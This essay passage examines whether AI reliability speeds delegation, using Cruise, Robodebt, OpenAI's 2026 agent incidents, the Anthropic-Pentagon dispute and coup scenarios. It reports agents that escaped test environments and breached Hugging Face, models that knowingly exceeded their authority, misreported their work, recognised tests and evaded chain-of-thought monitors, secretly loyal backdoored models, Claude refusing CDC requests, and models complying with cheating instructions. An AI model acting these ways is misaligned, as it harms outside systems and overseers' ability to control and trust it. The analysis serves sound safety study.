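| How long until it stopped | 22 days after the collision | more than six months after the first incidents in April | more than four years after it began |

In both cases, the first person to suffer was someone other than the deployer. California could quickly turn Cruise's failure into a problem for Cruise, but under Robodebt, a false debt that someone paid counted as money saved, so the department's budget looked better the more mistakes the software made. For the invented firm in the 2020 section, each failure had at least some cost, so a reviewer was worth paying if the AI was bad enough. When failures bring in money, a deployer that looks only at its budget would not pay for a reviewer at any error rate.

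Robodebt's failures were also harder to recognise. Anyone could see that a car had failed when it dragged a pedestrian, but a letter about income from five years ago could easily be right. Many recipients assumed they had made a mistake, or paid because arguing was too much trouble. People who saw a pattern, such as Carney, could act on only one case at a time.

The DMV also had the advantage that it didn't run the taxis and lost nothing by stopping them. In Australia, the organisation that could end the scheme quickly had also promised the savings. That is a reason to expect more cases like Robodebt in government than in business, where companies answer to regulators and customers can often leave. People who depend on welfare can't claim it from another government instead.

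Alignment might not have prevented Robodebt, because the software did what the department had designed it to do. An AI that faithfully carried out the same instructions would have sent the same letters. It would have helped only if it had noticed that the method didn't measure what the department was legally required to measure, and if officials had listened. They had already ignored lawyers who told them about the problem.

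### Failures as a prompt to take back control

These cases give some support to the worry that reliable AI will lead to a quiet loss of control. The collision in San Francisco led California to take Cruise's cars off the road, and incidents in construction zones led it to close the freeways to Waymo. Robodebt's failure ended a whole method of raising debts and led to a royal commission, which recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in government, including a clear way for people to challenge them. Nobody would have had a reason to do any of this if the systems had worked well. Waymo's service on ordinary streets has few serious crashes and has spread to 15 cities, with much less resistance than its freeway service met.

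The other side can point to the 381,000 people who paid an average of nearly A$2,000 each under Robodebt, which the government's own lawyers had warned against in 2014. A more accurate method would have spared most of them. And if Waymo's figures are even roughly right, its reliability has prevented hundreds of injuries that human drivers would have caused.

People also took back only limited control. Riders in San Francisco could still use another company's driverless taxis after Cruise left. In Australia, employers now report wages to the tax office every payday, and the welfare agency uses those figures to pre-fill recipients' income reports. Recipients can check the numbers before submitting them, which is an improvement. But a better automated system replaced the one that failed, and the officials who once phoned employers for pay records didn't get that work back.

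On balance, this looks like a poor argument for tolerating unreliable AI. Failures led to quick action in California because a regulator already had the power to suspend a permit, and in November 2026 it used that power although nobody had reported an injury. In Australia, no outside body could easily stop the scheme, and it continued for years despite hundreds of thousands of failures. Someone who wants people to keep control would probably do better to create such powers in advance than to hope that a disaster prompts action. The worriers can reply that governments seldom create these powers until something has gone wrong.

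## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the model it did not release

California could take Cruise's cars off the road because Cruise needed the state's permission to run them. OpenAI largely decides for itself when a model is fit to release, so a badly behaved model stays off the market only if the company's leaders hold it back. Wei Dai's argument assumes that they would. Events in 2026 tested that assumption. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, and the company paused training twice. It also scrapped a planned model because the model didn't reliably keep to what users had authorised.

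### Dai's argument about visible problems

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. He thinks they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while such a problem looks unsolved. But they may well deploy it despite an illegible problem, one that is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible ones. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent human extinction, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like work that makes AI more capable.

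Suppose a developer will release a powerful system once its agents stop exceeding their instructions, and researchers need six years to solve that problem. They need five years to solve a second problem, which nobody in management understands, so they will have solved both by the release. If extra funding lets them solve the first problem in three years, the developer will release the system two years before they solve the second. But if someone convinces management that the second problem is real, the developer will wait for that solution too. This is why Dai thinks making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

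Readers asked Dai for examples. For most companies, he said, the legible problems include models that express a wish to wipe out humanity or help terrorists on request. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, he guessed that the problem most likely to delay a release was "wokeness". He had left illegible problems out of the post because he expected most readers to dismiss them as unreal, but he pointed to a list of unsolved philosophical questions. One participant suggested gradual disempowerment as an example. Another replied that it is obvious to some people, while others think it stops being a problem once AI is aligned. If company leaders hold the second view, alignment research could hasten disempowerment by removing their last objection to deployment, whether or not customers come to trust AI more.

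### What the commenters objected to

Several commenters doubted that visible problems stop anyone from deploying AI. One called Dai's premise the "halt assumption" and cited Grok, xAI's chatbot, as a counterexample. About a week after Grok produced antisemitic output, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter thought competition would push companies to deploy even a system with a demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophe. A third compared AI models with other online software, which companies release early because they can fix faults with an update.

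The xAI contract isn't conclusive, since a chatbot that insults people is more embarrassing than dangerous. As one participant said, the AI systems of the time weren't very dangerous, so their release reveals little about what leaders would do with dangerous ones.

Dai replied that anyone who doubts the premise can replace "legible safety problems" with problems "actually likely to gate deployment", and the conclusion still follows. That saves the argument but limits it to problems that really do delay a release, and someone has to find out which those are. One commenter thought that many important and visible problems don't. Dai's post had begun with his unease at hearing that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. The commenter argued that Anthropic wouldn't delay a model because of a mediocre model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, so if Carlsmith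 improved the spec, the model would be safer and would arrive no sooner. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can test ideas on a problem once it shows up in real systems, so the best time to work on it may be when it becomes legible.

John Wentworth, who made the complaint about RLHF, distrusted arguments that say, roughly, that if we improve something, people will respond badly, so we shouldn't improve it. He wrote that the standard reply is that "good things are good", and that a more sophisticated one is to fix the bad response, though he didn't necessarily endorse either. Dai answered that the same reply would excuse capabilities research, because people eventually want a capable AI as well as a safe one, and a capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought the two cases differed because capabilities research builds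 the dangerous thing directly.

Dai's comparison shows that "good things are good" can't settle the question alone, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of research are equally harmful. Making an agent more obedient may bring it to market sooner, but it also reduces the damage the agent does once released. Making it more skilled but no more obedient may also speed its release, without that safety benefit. Whether more obedience improves safety overall depends on how much sooner the release comes and how much better the released system behaves, which OpenAI's record in 2026 helps to estimate.

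### The July breach and the first pause

In mid-July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyber attacks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They also broke into four other services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). More than 1,000 agents took part, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that they reached outside systems while trying to complete their assignment. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

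The public couldn't yet use the model behind the breach. One commenter on Dai's post had warned that an AI could also do great harm before deployment, during training or testing, and the breach was a modest example. A developer that withholds a model until it behaves well still has to run it to find out how it behaves, so withholding it protects outsiders only if the tests are secure.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on certain tasks, including tasks where the models could execute code. In a later post, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the broader kind of training that includes RLHF, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it used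 smaller runs to check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Customers could use its existing products throughout.

OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Whether the rules became stricter or looser, OpenAI was changing rules that its own models had to meet. This makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether a visible problem delayed a release or OpenAI changed what counts as a problem so that it could release a model.

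### GPT-6 Astra goes on sale

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, less than two months after the breach. The company had judged that the model reached the "critical" level for cyber attacks under its framework, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit new weaknesses in well-protected systems without a person's help.

Before the release, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute stressed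 that no real system was harmed and that the model might have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

An agent that recognises a limit and ignores it is a clear failure of intent alignment. OpenAI probably knew of at least some of these results when it released the model, because its report on the model's safety tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated the day the rollout began and has a section on the institute's alignment tests. The company may have relied on the safeguards that the tests left out. Even so, it released the model despite a problem that its leaders could see and that had just embarrassed them at Hugging Face.

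### The second pause and the withheld model

On 25 September, OpenAI reported that an agent in training, which should have been working offline, had got past its network restrictions five days earlier and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It was also reviewing its newer models' behaviour in earlier tests, and had found that an experimental model had accessed an Australian health system database.

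Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The agent that reached the chatbot ran on a different model. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra carried on with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work. It showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, as Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

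GPT-6.1 Astra was also more capable and had improved on what OpenAI calls model laziness, the habit of stopping before a difficult task is finished. Jain described a trade-off between persisting through obstacles and respecting limits. An agent that can't open a file might give up, ask for access or look for another way in, and training it not to give up may encourage it to look for another way in.

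GPT-6.1 Astra is unusually good evidence on whether intent alignment affects deployment separately from skill. The coding agents probably improved in both at once, but Astra was more skilled and less obedient than the previous model, and OpenAI chose not to deploy it. This supports the claim that better alignment leads to more delegation, at least for a model meant to work with less human help than the last one.

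The evidence comes from OpenAI's own description of its tests, and the company had several reasons to be careful. A model that misreports its work is both unsafe and a poor product, and the press was already covering the company's security failures. Altman had also joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development. Dai's argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motive. If commercial embarrassment held the model back, research that removes the cause of that embarrassment will still make the next release come sooner.

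### What OpenAI released next

OpenAI continued to release other models after deciding to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. It had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the decision, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. On 7 October, it published a safety report on updated versions of both. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported that on 23 October the company announced it had resumed training its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring the models from the internet. On 26 October, OpenAI published a safety report on another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

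The changes that OpenAI announced when it resumed training were mostly about containment. An agent without internet access can't reach an outside chatbot, whatever it is trying to do. So Dai's argument, if it holds, applies to containment work as well as alignment research. Engineers who build a better test environment also remove a visible reason to wait, without making the model any more obedient.

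OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that the launch came days before Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, went public. OpenAI advertised the new model as better at following users' directions when making slides, documents and spreadsheets.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the system card at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the card, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI judged that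 this was the first model released outside the company to reach the "high" level for AI self-improvement, and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

OpenAI's advice to developers shows how customers face the trade-off that Jain described. When GPT-6.2 Astra is unsure what the user wants, it may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that the company's guide includes instructions developers can use to make the model pause less often. These tell it to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions and to ask only if the scope changes significantly, it gets stuck or the user has to make a decision. It should still check before doing anything destructive. A model that stops to ask leaves more decisions to people, and OpenAI expects some customers to want it to leave fewer.

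### Did a visible problem delay deployment?

When people say a company "paused" AI, they may mean that it made a delay of a few weeks, withheld one model or ended development. OpenAI did the first two in 2026.

| Episode | What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pause, announced in August | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | smaller training runs and customer products |
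| Second pause, September to October | training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | about four weeks | releases of other models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | public release | permanently, with a successor 50 days later | work on the underlying model |

None of the entries in the table is a lasting halt. But OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a failure its leaders could see, even though a rival was about to raise a great deal of money, so the commenters who thought that visible problems stop nobody were also wrong in this case.

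If GPT-6.1 Astra had behaved better, OpenAI would have released it in October. Customers instead got a new flagship model on 17 November. Alignment research good enough to fix Astra in time would therefore have brought a release forward by roughly 17 to 47 days. That fits Critch's 2020 phrase "a bit earlier", and as with his treaties, the time would matter mainly if it added up from one model to the next.

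The standard that OpenAI applied matters more than the length of the delay. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its known tendency to exceed its authority, then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was worse. It released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but less candid about obstacles, even though a lack of candour had been one reason for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI seems to have been refusing to release a model that behaves clearly worse than the last one, rather than refusing to deploy until a problem is solved. Three models are too few to be sure of this, and OpenAI may have weighed many results that it hasn't described.

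If that is roughly the rule, both sides are partly right. A standard set by the previous model works much like Critch's fixed level of reliability. More skilled agents may find more ways to exceed their instructions, so OpenAI would need continual alignment progress just to keep behaviour steady and continue releasing models. Alignment research would then mainly keep releases on schedule, as Critch and Dai feared. It would also be useful, because a more capable agent can cause more damage each time it oversteps, and a company under pressure might lower its standard if it couldn't meet it.

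The results on test awareness fit Dai's worry about illegible problems better than the overstepping does. A user notices when an agent deletes the wrong file, but a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test gets reassuring scores, and the people deciding on its release rely on those scores. Mowshowitz argues that test results will become more misleading over time, so a similar score for a newer model implies that OpenAI is losing ground. But OpenAI published these findings in its system card. Its leaders could read about the problem and deployed anyway, so a problem can be legible in Dai's sense and still not hold up a release. The case therefore supports his amended version, which is about problems that actually hold up deployment.

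Dai also warned in the thread against basing the case for caution on a single visible problem. He thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, relied too heavily on the risk that a misaligned AI takes over, because an alignment breakthrough would leave the public with no reason to hold back. OpenAI's second pause followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. The company paused because an agent had reached the internet, and it resumed once agents could no longer do so.

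### Whether customers pulled back

OpenAI's customers also had to decide how far to trust its agents. The technology news site VentureBeat regularly asks companies whether they let AI agents change production systems (the live software that customers use) if the changes pass automated tests, without human review. In July, 75% of companies with autonomous agents allowed this for some changes or were working to allow it within a year. That share fell to 56% in August, as Plumb (2026) reported in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

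This is what we would expect if companies delegate less after they see agents fail, and the breach of Hugging Face became public in July. But the survey is weak evidence for it, because each wave drew on a separate group of VentureBeat readers and panel members who had chosen to take part, rather than a random sample. The waves were also small. In August, 16% of the 140 respondents didn't use autonomous agents, which leaves about 118. The July wave had 108 respondents, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake*, or about 90 if a similar share had no agents. If these had been random samples, a 19-point drop would be too large to put down to chance, but the true fall could still be anywhere from about 6 to 32 points.

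The August group also contained more people with the final say on buying AI, 53% compared with 44% in July. That can't explain the fall, because these buyers were more willing than other respondents to do without human review in both months, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among the buyers alone, the share willing to do without review fell from 88% to 61%. But the proportion of respondents using OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a single month. Companies seldom adopt new software that fast, so the two groups probably differed in ways that VentureBeat didn't measure.

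The July figure may also have been unusually high. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in the June wave of 157 companies, two-thirds allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them. If that figure covers only companies with agents, the fall from June to August was about 10 points, which could be due to chance even if the samples were random. If it covers everyone who answered, the comparable August figure is 47%, and the fall from June is as large as the fall from July.

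Companies also had reasons of their own to become cautious. In an August survey, 61% of those that tested agents before deployment said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of a customer within the past year. Such failures could make executives cautious even if they had not read about Hugging Face. Plumb says the data don't establish the cause. The public call to slow AI development by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can't have been responsible, because he made it in September, after the survey.

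The survey covers one narrow kind of delegation, and it covers plans as well as practice. Of the August respondents with agents, 32% already let some low-risk changes through without review. Many more companies than in July said they would keep their reviewers, but the share that expected human review to grow most among their investments in reliability was about the same, at 30%.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's revenue rose by about 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The breach, the first pause and the start of the second all happened in that quarter, between July and September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said annualised revenue, which projects the current rate of sales over a year, grew by 70% in the quarter and doubled among businesses. Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada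 crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026) reports that he credited the GPT-5.6 Sol model and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI launched two days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

Revenue doesn't measure how closely customers check the AI they buy. A company can double its spending on agents and still review every change they make. So the growth doesn't contradict the survey, and both would fit customers who used more AI and watched it more carefully.

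At the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, much the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter largely blamed the disappointing reception of GPT-6.2. But GPT-6.2 was on sale for only the last two weeks of those two months. Before that, OpenAI had no new flagship because it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so that decision may have caused part of the shortfall. Anthropic, meanwhile, raised $81 billion in its share sale. If OpenAI's leaders conclude that withholding a model lost them customers while a rival grew, they may be less willing to do it again.

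## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't fit for its customers. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic told a customer, the US military, that its Claude models weren't reliable enough for one military use and that another use was wrong however well the models performed. The military didn't accept that this was Anthropic's decision to make. Obedience matters more to an army than to an insurer or a software firm, because an army exists to carry out orders.

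### What the Pentagon asked for

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while those terms applied. In July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

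On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to all contracts for AI services. His AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) gave officials 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to them. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he told officials to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. The department had to accept, he wrote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define alignment, and he may have meant agreement between offices rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

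Six months earlier, the White House had treated unpredictable AI as an obstacle. Its AI Action Plan, in a passage reproduced by Insurance Journal (2025), notes that experts often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The plan says that "this lack of predictability, in turn, can make it challenging to use advanced AI" in defence, national security and other areas where lives are at stake. The passage is part of a recommendation to invest in interpretability, control and robustness. If the passage is right, research that makes AI more predictable will lead armies to delegate more to it. But *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) also opens with a statement in which Trump calls technological dominance a national security imperative. A government that believes both things may pay for the research and deploy the AI before the research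 is finished.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions.

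The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the day before the deadline, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and only wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes". Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* includes a fuller quotation, in which he referred to weapons "that operate without human involvement".

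The two sides were fighting over uses that the Pentagon said it didn't want. For Hegseth, the issue was whether a supplier could veto military operations. An elected government has a strong claim to make such decisions itself, and an officer can't run an operation that depends on a company's permission. Amodei thought the word "lawful" allowed too much. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he gave the example that American agencies can buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life.

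### Which objections would progress remove?

Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that would apply however well the system worked. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and said it hadn't accepted.

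The division isn't exact. Anthropic also warned the department that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. That is a reliability problem, much like coding agents reading files nobody had asked them to read. On weapons, Amodei wanted oversight and guardrails as well as better models.

| Use | Objection based on reliability | Objection based on values | What better alignment would change |
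|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Claude might collect more than its user intended | it conflicts with democratic values, and the law is out of date | less accidental collection, but a better surveillance tool |
| Fully autonomous weapons | AI makes too many mistakes and lacks the judgment of trained troops | none to the weapons as such, given proper oversight | most of the objection would go |

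Anthropic thus described a deployment bar for weapons, although the supplier set this one rather than the deployer. Research that made Claude reliable enough to meet the bar would remove the company's main stated reason for keeping people in the decision to kill, and Anthropic offered to help with that research. Few companies are likely to state the link from reliability to delegation more directly. The value *v* of keeping a person in the process, from the 2020 section, is also plausibly much larger here than in an insurance office, because a soldier can refuse to fire.

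People who expect AI to be deployed whether or not alignment improves can cite the Pentagon's choice of suppliers. xAI won a contract in 2025 just after its chatbot produced antisemitic output, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Anthropic's restrictions therefore held back only Claude. These events fit the first view better than the worry that alignment progress speeds delegation, but they are evidence about contract terms, and a government that insists on the right to do something may still not do it. The department's threats also suggest that it didn't think Claude was easy to replace.

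### The designation and the two courts

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The designation is meant for adversaries who might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the official who had written the department's four-page justification, sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here".

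The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California permanently blocked one designation on 27 August, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The department had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but the court found that the company can't access a model once the department has installed it and can't see the department's prompts. The disputed terms existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Lin also noted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability had been the real problem, the department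 would have had the same problem with Claude's replacements.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier were enough to justify the designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. On 25 September, the same two judges upheld the designation. They accepted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that the department "reasonably feared" it might design the model not to perform tasks the contract allowed. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude and to bar contractors from using it in their work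 for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

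On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the company, arguing that no developer could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels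 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two sides meant different things by an unreliable model. Amodei feared that Claude would make mistakes, while the appeals judges accepted a fear that it wouldn't follow orders. A model that declines a lawful order is less intent-aligned with the officer who gave it, even if its reasons are good, so a military that asks for better aligned AI may just be asking for AI that obeys.

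### Subordinates who can refuse

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or change sides. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained Mikhail Gorbachev wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Commanders refused, and the coup collapsed on its third day. This check on rulers often fails, as it did when Australian officials ran the Robodebt welfare debt scheme despite legal advice against it.

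According to an argument known as the alignment trap, controllable AI would remove the check altogether. The argument starts from the limits on past dictatorships. Stalin could never be sure what the people around him were thinking. The East German secret police relied on informants who could lie or switch allegiance, and Soviet planners couldn't process enough information to run an economy. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants would have none of these weaknesses. So the better researchers become at controlling AI, the more completely a government or company could act as a single body.

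This can happen without any AI rebelling. A misaligned AI planning to seize power would have to hide its abilities until it could win, but a government with obedient AI could build up control openly, and most voters might see nothing unusual in it.

Another part of the argument is that controllable AI attracts investment, which brings dangerous systems sooner. This is close to Critch's point about deployment day. People who accept the argument want to strengthen traditional checks on power and perhaps slow AI development. Some also want safety researchers to consider keeping their methods secret.

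If alignment fails, a very capable AI that nobody can control could take the power that rulers would gain in the alignment trap. Copies of one AI could coordinate at least as well as a dictator's staff. Most of the argument about rulers with AI therefore applies equally to AI without rulers. Which would be worse depends on the ruler and the AI. People who think an AI takeover is likely without alignment research will probably still want the research, even if it helps some dictators, while those who think it unlikely have more reason to worry about the trap.

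Critics also doubt that disobedient AI would slow anyone down, because developers have kept building more powerful models without solving the problem. OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports this, since its agents' break-ins delayed it only briefly. The success of ChatGPT is better evidence for the commercial half of the argument.

The strength of the objection also depends on the kind of safety research. Safety research could help a would-be dictator by making AI a better tool, or by easing the fear that the AI will turn on its master. Experiments that demonstrate the dangers of AI do neither, and may even increase that fear. AI control, the study of how to limit the damage from an AI that nobody can trust, seems less useful for seizing power than alignment does. It might reassure some people who would otherwise hold back, but many would-be dictators probably wouldn't worry enough about a scheming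 AI to wait. The objection applies most to research that teaches an AI to follow its operator's instructions, which makes up much of intent alignment.

### How a few people could seize power with loyal AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave a fuller account in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They describe three ways AI could let a small group take over a country, including an established democracy.

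1. Leaders could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer only to them. A president who wanted to ignore an election result would then need far fewer people to cooperate.
2. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally while secretly serving that person. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so they could pass the loyalty on to later models, including ones that an army buys in good faith.
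3. A few people could have sole access to the most capable systems. These might plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons, like a huge staff of experts that nobody else can hire.

A coup of this kind needs AI that reliably does what the plotters want. An agent that misreports its work, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, would be of little use to them. So better alignment makes such a coup more feasible, as the alignment trap implies.

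Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to adopt rules against AI helping with coups and to build systems that follow those rules. They also want auditors to search models for secret loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems. They don't conclude that researchers should leave AI disobedient. Searching a model for hidden loyalties is also alignment research, so alignment research would contribute to the defence against coups as well as to the threat.

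Training AI to refuse unlawful orders would restore some of the check that human soldiers provide. It also seems compatible with the Pentagon's demand, which covered only lawful uses. But someone has to decide what is lawful. The model will never refuse if the user decides, but if the model decides, it will sometimes reject a lawful order by mistake, and an officer will see that as the kind of veto Hegseth objected to.

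In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident against the company in the litigation. Under the September ruling, a department can also exclude a supplier because it fears that the supplier's model will refuse tasks. A company acting alone therefore risks losing its military customers if it trains its models to judge orders, and the refusals may not last unless a legislature requires them of every supplier.

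### How often people and machines carry out dishonest instructions

Some experimental evidence suggests that machines refuse less often than people. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could profit by lying. Some reported the number themselves, while others had a machine do it.

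About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to tell the machine exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they only set a goal for it, somewhere between accuracy and profit, the share fell to 12–16%. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they don't have to tell the machine explicitly to lie.

In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. People and models both nearly always followed honest instructions. When the instructions called for cheating as much as possible, people complied 42% of the time and models 93%. In a second task, about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26% and 61%. Köbis and colleagues found a similar pattern with several models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Warnings reduced the models' compliance with instructions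 to cheat but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's instructions, which a person who wants to cheat won't include.

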